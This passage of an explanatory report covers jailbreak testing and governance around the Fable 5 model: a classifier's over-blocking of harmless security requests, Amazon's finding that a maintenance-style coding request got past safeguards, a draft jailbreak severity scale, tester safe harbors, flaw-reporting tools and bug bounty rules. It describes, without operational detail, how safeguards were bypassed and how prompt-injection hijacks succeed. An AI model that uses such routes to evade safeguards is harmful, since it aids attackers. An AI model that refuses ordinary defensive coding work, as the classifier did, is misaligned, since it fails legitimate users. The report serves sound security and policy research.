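Anthropic admitted that the new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Some increase is almost unavoidable, because attackers and defenders ask for many of the same things and there are far more defenders. As a hypothetical example, if 100 of a million coding requests came from attackers, a classifier that caught 99 of those and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would block 9,999 harmless requests. A stricter version that wrongly flagged 2% would block another 9,999 harmless requests and catch at most one more from an attacker.

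From the start, Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, which it called the "safety margin". An attacker who gets past the classifier may then reach only requests within this margin and nothing dangerous. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models, and users noticed. SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public* quotes an IBM researcher who complained that the model rejected anything remotely connected to cybersecurity, even a request to read a blog post. Another security specialist said that asking for secure code was enough to trigger a block.

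Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour in the report, and that any attempt would make the model worse for defenders. The new classifier seems to have meaningfully fixed the behaviour, but it also seems to have made the model worse for defenders, as she predicted. It is hard to say how much worse, because Anthropic published the share of attacks that the classifier blocked but not how many more harmless requests it blocked.

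The repair probably did more to end the dispute than to make attacks harder. Handing blocked requests to Opus 4.8 makes blocking less disruptive, since most users still get a competent answer, but it may also make blocking less effective. In Anthropic's own tests, Opus 4.8 could identify the same vulnerabilities that Fable 5 had identified in Amazon's report. An attacker blocked by the new classifier could therefore get much the same help from Opus 4.8, unless that model's own safeguards prevent it.

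### Grading jailbreaks by severity

Much of the argument in June came down to whether Amazon's finding was serious, and the two sides had no agreed way to decide. After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, on which it had been working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Its model was the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, with which the software industry rates ordinary flaws, as Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* explains. Reviewers score a jailbreak on four points:

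- **Capability gain:** how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, including weaker AI models
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or offensive tasks the same technique works on
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill with AI models an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could learn the technique

Reviewers add up the scores to get a severity level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Reviewers may raise the level, for example if no quick fix is possible, but they may not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, they stop and record CJS-0.

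For example, a classifier might wrongly block questions about how a famous computer worm spread in 1988, and somebody might find a wording that gets the model to answer them. If the wording also works for twenty other historical attacks, succeeds on the first try, and is widely shared online, the jailbreak would rate very high on breadth, ease and discoverability. But any encyclopedia has the same information, so the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak is CJS-0. A tally of jailbreaks would still give it the same weight as one that let a novice shut down a power grid.

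Four days after the withdrawal, the bug-bounty firm 0DIN published *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026). It reported that 130 jailbreaks the firm already knew of worked on Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The fall suggests that Anthropic's safeguards had improved against known techniques. But the count doesn't measure severity, and a single CJS-4 jailbreak among the 11 would be an emergency, even though 11 at CJS-0 would only be a nuisance.

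The severity of a jailbreak can also change while the model stays the same. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw that month would have been severe, because no other tool could find it. Today every scanner detects it, so the same jailbreak would score zero.

Amazon's technique would probably also be CJS-0 under these rules, provided that weaker models really could do everything in the report. The scale is open to challenge here because it measures what one jailbreak adds to the tools already available. If several companies sell models that can all do something dangerous, a jailbreak of any one of them adds nothing. That is workable for a company deciding which repair to make first, but a government worried about the total amount of harm may not accept that a danger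 should be rated informational once enough companies' models pose it. The scale's first draft also came from a company that had just lost its best product for 19 days over a finding that the scale would probably put at its lowest level.

### What the release added to the tests

Amazon's finding is weaker evidence for public exposure than its timing suggests, though it surfaced within two days of the release, after weeks of organised testing. The finders were professional researchers at a company that had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and had used Mythos since April. They gave the same code to Fable 5, Mythos and Opus, a comparison that only Anthropic's chosen partners could make. They also may not have acted on their own initiative, because Politico's source said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model.

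The step that got past the safeguards seems to have required only ordinary access to Fable 5. Thousands of programmers may have done something similar that week without noticing, because someone who asks the model to fix code and gets a fix has no reason to report a failure. Amazon's researchers noticed because they knew where the flaws were and had already seen the model refuse a more direct request. In that respect, their work was closer to a planned test than to public experimentation.

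Anthropic's planners had built most of their testing around plainly offensive tasks, and the tests did not cover a request that looked like maintenance. This supports the old complaint that planned testing finds only the kinds of problems its planners specify. But Anthropic did not necessarily have to release the model to discover this weakness. It already trusted Amazon with a less restricted version and could have asked the same researchers to attack Fable 5 in May and let them choose their own targets.

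Anthropic's pre-release statement that nobody had found a universal jailbreak also held up, since Amazon's technique was narrow. As of 30 June, Anthropic still knew of no universal jailbreak of Fable 5, and FAR.AI's automated search later found none either. But officials wanted to know whether anyone could reach the dangerous abilities behind the safeguards at all, and the absence of a universal jailbreak could not answer that question.

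Anthropic did not specify exactly which cyber requests the classifiers were supposed to stop until after the model's return, when it published a detailed list. The work in the Amazon report falls into three of the list's categories. Repairing simple or known flaws is benign, and the classifiers should allow it. Finding flaws that other models can also find is low-risk, though the classifiers often block it as a safety margin. Developing exploits is high-risk, and the classifiers should block it. The single exploit demonstration therefore looks like a real but minor failure by Anthropic's own standard, even though the company described everything in the report as routine defensive work.

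## 2024 to December 2026: who may test and who learns the results

Amazon had invested billions in Anthropic, so its researchers had little reason to fear losing their accounts for attacking Fable 5. Independent testers often do fear this, because a systematic test can involve thousands of hostile requests that look like abuse in a company's monitoring. Public exposure helps a developer only if people report the failures they find, and they may hesitate if reporting means admitting that they broke the terms of service.

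### Protection for good-faith testers

Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, pointed out that leading companies' terms of service prohibited jailbreaking, even for research. A company that caught someone doing it could close the account without explanation, or sue. The 23 researchers knew of cases where OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who had been investigating whether its image generator copied existing works.

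Fear of suspension also led some researchers to test milder attacks than the ones that worried them most, or to show their results only to close contacts. Much of the work focused on Meta's Llama 2, partly because people could run it on their own computers without risking suspension. A model might therefore have few published weaknesses only because its company's terms discouraged testing. These observations come from informal conversations among the researchers and their colleagues, so they cannot show how common the problem was. They also leave out anyone who gave up before starting, and strict terms probably affected those people most.

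Longpre and colleagues asked companies for two promises. Under a legal safe harbor, a company would not sue testers who followed its disclosure rules. This promise would cover the American laws against unauthorised access to computers and against bypassing the technical protection of copyrighted works. Under a technical safe harbor, the company would also try not to penalise these testers' accounts. It could let universities or nonprofits approve researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse. Or it could keep suspending accounts but let testers appeal, with published criteria and a deadline for its answer.

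The obvious worry is that criminals would pose as researchers. Longpre and colleagues reply that the legal promise depends on conduct, which a court can examine afterwards. Someone who exploited a jailbreak, or published it too early, would lose the protection. This reply works well for lawsuits but less well for account suspensions, because a company has to decide whether to cut off a suspicious user long before any court hears the case. Advance approval solves that problem by going back to selecting testers, though someone other than the developer would choose them. Neither promise would protect anyone from criminal prosecution.

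A promise also gives little protection if the company alone decides who acted in good faith. Meta and Anthropic both kept that decision for themselves in 2024. Longpre and colleagues considered the most important condition of a legal safe harbor to be that companies no longer make this decision alone.

Companies have adopted parts of the proposal. OpenAI extended its safe harbor to "academic model safety research" after reading a draft, although the researchers found the new wording ambiguous. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting the idea, according to Stanford HAI. In January 2026 HackerOne published a standard promise that its customers can adopt. Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing* (2026) explains that companies that adopt it agree not to sue good-faith AI researchers, to waive some of their terms of service,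 and to support researchers against claims by third parties. The promise covers only systems the company owns or controls. CyberScoop reported that one reason for the promise is that the US Justice Department's 2022 policy of not prosecuting good-faith security research may not cover all AI research.

Anthropic's terms have changed less on the disputed point. In May 2026 the rules of its public bounty for ordinary software flaws still gave the company "final and sole discretion" over who was acting in good faith, though it said it would generally presume good faith if people followed the rules. The programme does not cover jailbreaks. Anthropic asks people to report them by email, but it is unclear whether the legal promise covers someone who found one without an invitation.

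### One report, many recipients

Testers who have permission still have to work out whom to tell about the flaws they find. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, run by developers, security agencies and incident databases. Their forms ranged from seven fields to 53, and only three systems accepted anonymous reports. Many experienced AI researchers did not know how to report a flaw to OpenAI or Anthropic, which may help explain why so many jailbreaks end up on social media.

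Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers shared the reports they received with competitors, even when the competitors' models plausibly had the same weakness. Gray Swan's contests showed that different companies' models are often vulnerable to the same jailbreaks and prompt injections. Someone who reports such an attack to one company leaves the others exposed unless they fill in a separate form for each.

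The researchers built a free tool, also called FLARE-AI, to send one report to many recipients. It follows an earlier proposal from 2025 in accepting any kind of flaw, whether or not it has caused harm. The form begins with three yes-or-no questions:

- Has the flaw already caused harm?
- Could someone with bad intentions use it?
- Does it involve child sexual abuse material?

If the answer to the third is yes, the tool directs the reporter to the proper authorities and stops, because even possessing the evidence can be illegal. Otherwise, the first two answers determine which questions follow. Only six of up to 30 fields are compulsory. The tool then produces a file in a standard format that other organisations' software can read, and suggests recipients based on the model involved. The reporter can download the file without sending it to anyone, or choose recipients from dozens of developers,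 agencies and databases. The tool does not keep a copy.

Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Several organisations committed to connecting their systems to the tool. That is promising, but nobody has yet measured whether the tool leads to more reports or faster fixes.

Easier reporting could also worsen the shortage of people to check reports. At DEF CON in 2024, judges worked all weekend on 200 reports. In Help Net Security's *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO* (2026), Kara Sprague says that the number of HackerOne programmes covering AI systems doubled in two years, while valid reports of AI vulnerabilities rose by 222%. HackerOne earns money from such programmes, but companies' rules also suggest that they are struggling with the volume of reports. Anthropic, for example, may close AI-written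 reports that nobody has checked. A standard form makes reports easier to sort, but someone still has to decide whether each one is right. Each additional organisation that receives an unrepaired jailbreak could also leak it.

### What the bounties pay for

In August 2024, Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* reported that no technology company had a formal process for paying outsiders who found safety flaws in a chatbot's answers. By December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had several, with very different rules.

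| Programme | Pays for | Entry | Top reward | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty | Hijacked agents, leaked company information, evasion of account controls | Public | $7,500 | No rule in the launch announcement |
| OpenAI Bio Bounty Program | Universal jailbreaks in biology | By application | $50,000 | Non-disclosure agreement |
| OpenAI Security Bug Bounty | Software vulnerabilities | Public | $172,000 with bonuses | OpenAI publishes confirmed flaws |
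| Anthropic Model Safety Bug Bounty | Universal jailbreaks in biology | By application | $35,000 | Non-disclosure agreement, even for repaired jailbreaks |

OpenAI (2026) opened its Safety Bug Bounty on 25 March for dangerous behaviour that does not count as a software vulnerability. It excluded jailbreaks, giving those that produce rude language or easily searchable information as examples. The exclusion is understandable given how quickly people at DEF CON had produced jailbreaks in bulk, but it also leaves an uninvited person who finds a way to get serious help with a cyberattack without a clear claim to a reward. OpenAI may make an exception if a flaw leads directly to harm and the report includes specific steps for fixing it. *Anthropic Cyber Jailbreak Bug Bounty & Severity Framework (Para Fable o "Mythos")* (2026), a post on the Spanish security blog El lado del mal, contrasts this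 policy with that of Anthropic, which began inviting reports of cyber jailbreaks through HackerOne after Fable 5 returned.

An attack that hijacks someone's agent must work at least half the time to qualify for OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty. This rule filters out flukes and lets OpenAI's staff reproduce the attack without hundreds of attempts. But it also excludes attacks that would be useful to criminals. A hidden instruction that works 10% of the time would hijack about 100 agents if someone emailed it to 1,000 people.

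The rule is also harder to apply than it looks, because OpenAI's announcement gives no number of attempts. When an attack's success rate is close to the limit, acceptance depends partly on chance. If staff tried each attack ten times and accepted those that worked at least five times, they would accept an attack with a true success rate of 40% about 37% of the time, and reject one with a true success rate of 60% about 17% of the time.

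Rewards for biology jailbreaks are much larger, but only people the company has approved can earn them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), which opened to applicants in April, offered $25,000 to the first person whose single prompt got the model to answer five questions in a new chat without triggering moderation. In July OpenAI (2026) made the programme permanent and doubled the reward. Requiring a single prompt makes the results easy to compare, but someone who gets the same answers through a long conversation can receive only a smaller award, at OpenAI's discretion.

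Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) similarly uses a set of biological questions that only accepted participants see. Participants get free access to a copy of the newest model with its safety classifiers, strictly for testing. Because they have Anthropic's permission to attack the model, they get much of the protection that the technical safe harbor was supposed to provide. People whom Anthropic turns down, or who want to test for other harms, do not get this protection from the program.

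OpenAI's latest changes to its Security Bug Bounty make ordinary security work more attractive. Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026) reports that in November OpenAI raised its rewards for flaws of at least medium severity, so that the middle of the range is now, on average, over four times what it was. The company also added bonuses for well-written reports and for regular contributors, as well as short campaigns to test newly launched features. SecurityWeek gives a maximum of $7,500 for the separate Safety Bug Bounty. If that limit still applied in November, the top reward for a software flaw was about 23 times the top reward for a safety flaw. That difference would give skilled people a strong financial reason to choose security work, though the harm from stolen customer data may well justify some of it.

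### The dispute over open data

The hacker Pliny the Liberator, who announced a jailbreak of Fable 5 in June 2026, and several colleagues argue that findings from public effort should be published. Developers reply that publishing dangerous attacks helps people misuse their models.

The hackers object to terms like those of Anthropic's bounty. Participants may say that they took part, but they need permission to reveal any jailbreak, even one Anthropic has fixed, or any details of the questions and safeguards. Anthropic may store, share and publish everything they submit indefinitely, with no further obligation to them. People who don't win a reward therefore give the company a record of their ideas for free. Open contests such as Anthropic's 2025 demonstration raise the same issue.

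An open archive would let outsiders check a company's success rates and see which ideas people had already tried. Small developers who cannot afford a bounty could test their models against the archived attacks. Longpre and colleagues warned in 2024 that when researchers share results only with a few contacts, the work is harder for others to reproduce, and the most sensitive findings come out late.

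The developers' case is strongest for jailbreaks that give access to something dangerous. Anthropic's draft severity scale gives a technique the highest score for discoverability if it is already public, and zero if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. Publishing a jailbreak therefore raises its severity score even if the model stays the same.

Yet in the same document Anthropic endorses responsible publication of ordinary software flaws, arguing that defenders gain more from it than attackers. OpenAI publishes confirmed flaws in its own software under public reference numbers and credits the people who reported them, if they wish. The companies can defend treating jailbreaks differently, because a repaired program no longer contains the flaw, whereas a jailbreak may work again after a little rewording, or work on a competitor's model. That is a good reason to keep the wording of a biology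 jailbreak secret for a long time, perhaps permanently. But it doesn't justify withholding figures on how many people tried to find one, how long they took, how many succeeded, and how soon the company fixed the problem, since these wouldn't help anyone build a weapon.

Longpre and colleagues propose a safe harbor with a workable rule for less dangerous findings. Testers would keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, and could then publish them unless doing so broke the law. Contest organisers can avoid much of the conflict by choosing harmless targets, as HackAPrompt's organisers did.

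Secrecy can also prevent researchers from warning other developers, a problem the developers overlook in their argument. Anthropic promises in the rules of its public security bounty never to stop researchers from reporting similar vulnerabilities to other organisations. Participants in its jailbreak bounty, however, need its consent before disclosing a jailbreak outside the programme, with no exception for warning another developer. Jailbreaks are among the flaws most likely to affect several companies' models, so an exception would be more useful in the jailbreak bounty than in the security bounty. Allowing confidential warnings to other developers would not require any public release.

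### Who decides what counts as harm

Publishing the results would not change who decides what to test for. The research institute Data & Society argues in *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* that the public should help decide what counts as harm, as well as trying to elicit it. In every bounty described above, the company wrote the list of harms and its staff decide whether a report fits. Even in NIST's public pilot, the organisers set the rules for the apps that members of the public attacked, although a smaller team later assessed NIST's list of risks.

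A test's result can depend on who judges the answers. In Google DeepMind's STAR trial, raters from the group that an attack targeted were stricter about hate speech than other raters. If a company used only the other raters, the same model would appear safer.

Flaw reporting involves the same choice. FLARE-AI defines a flaw partly by whether it allows someone to violate a policy, so whoever writes the policy strongly influences what counts as a flaw. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that their categories reflect particular views of risk and that they consulted mainly North American and European organisations. The tool accepts every kind of flaw, so people can at least report a harm that no developer has listed, though the developer can still decline to act on the report.

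The public can help decide what to test for without doing the technical grading. A citizens' panel would be a poor judge of whether an answer about a pathogen was accurate enough to be dangerous. But a panel of benefit claimants, say, could decide which mistakes by an advice chatbot would hurt them most. Testers could then measure how often it makes those mistakes under a fixed plan, since a test with a new definition of harm every month could not show whether a model was improving. This would meet Data & Society's demand while using systematic testing, and it might do so better than an open contest in which the organisers had chosen every challenge.

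### What the rules require

The EU's AI Act favours tests that leave a written record. Longpre and colleagues quote a provision that requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to describe in detail their measures for "internal and/or external adversarial testing". Developers can do this easily if they plan, budget for and log their tests. The "and/or" wording does not by itself require them to let outsiders test their models.

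Developers of such models can also sign the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the act. Signatories commit to including open-ended testing in their evaluations, to look for unexpected behaviour. This commitment is official support for letting testers choose what to look for, but it does not require public exposure, because a few invited experts can do the testing in private.

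The United States relies mainly on early access for the government. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework giving officials access to leading models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). After the government forced the withdrawal of Fable 5 that month, Anthropic promised designated government partners more early access to future models that significantly advance capabilities, Quartz (2026) reported. AISI found jailbreaks within hours, so 30 days is long enough for experts to attack a model in depth. But early access for officials does not give independent testers access or require anyone to tell the public what the officials found.

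President Trump and the leaders of several AI companies later signed an agreement that supports independent auditors and safeguards against cyber, biological and chemical threats. It is not legally binding, though Trump called it "morally binding", according to a Bloomberg story retold in Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*. In November officials on the president's AI task force recommended that agencies limit companies' liability for cybersecurity incidents for 12 months, because fear of penalties might discourage companies from reporting them. Longpre and colleagues had made much the same argument in 2024 about independent researchers.

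Illinois has gone further than voluntary access. A law signed in July 2026 requires large developers of frontier models to have an independent audit every year from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Annual audits suit systematic testing because an auditor can compare a written plan with the records of what testers did. How well the audits find new weaknesses will depend on whether auditors attack the models or only check that the company followed its own procedures.

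Discoveries by ordinary users mostly enter official systems through incident reports, which Longpre and colleagues say governments are beginning to require. These reports usually concern harm that has already happened. A user who happens to find a dangerous jailbreak and does nothing with it may have caused no incident, so a regulator might hear about it only if the user knew where to report it and felt safe doing so.
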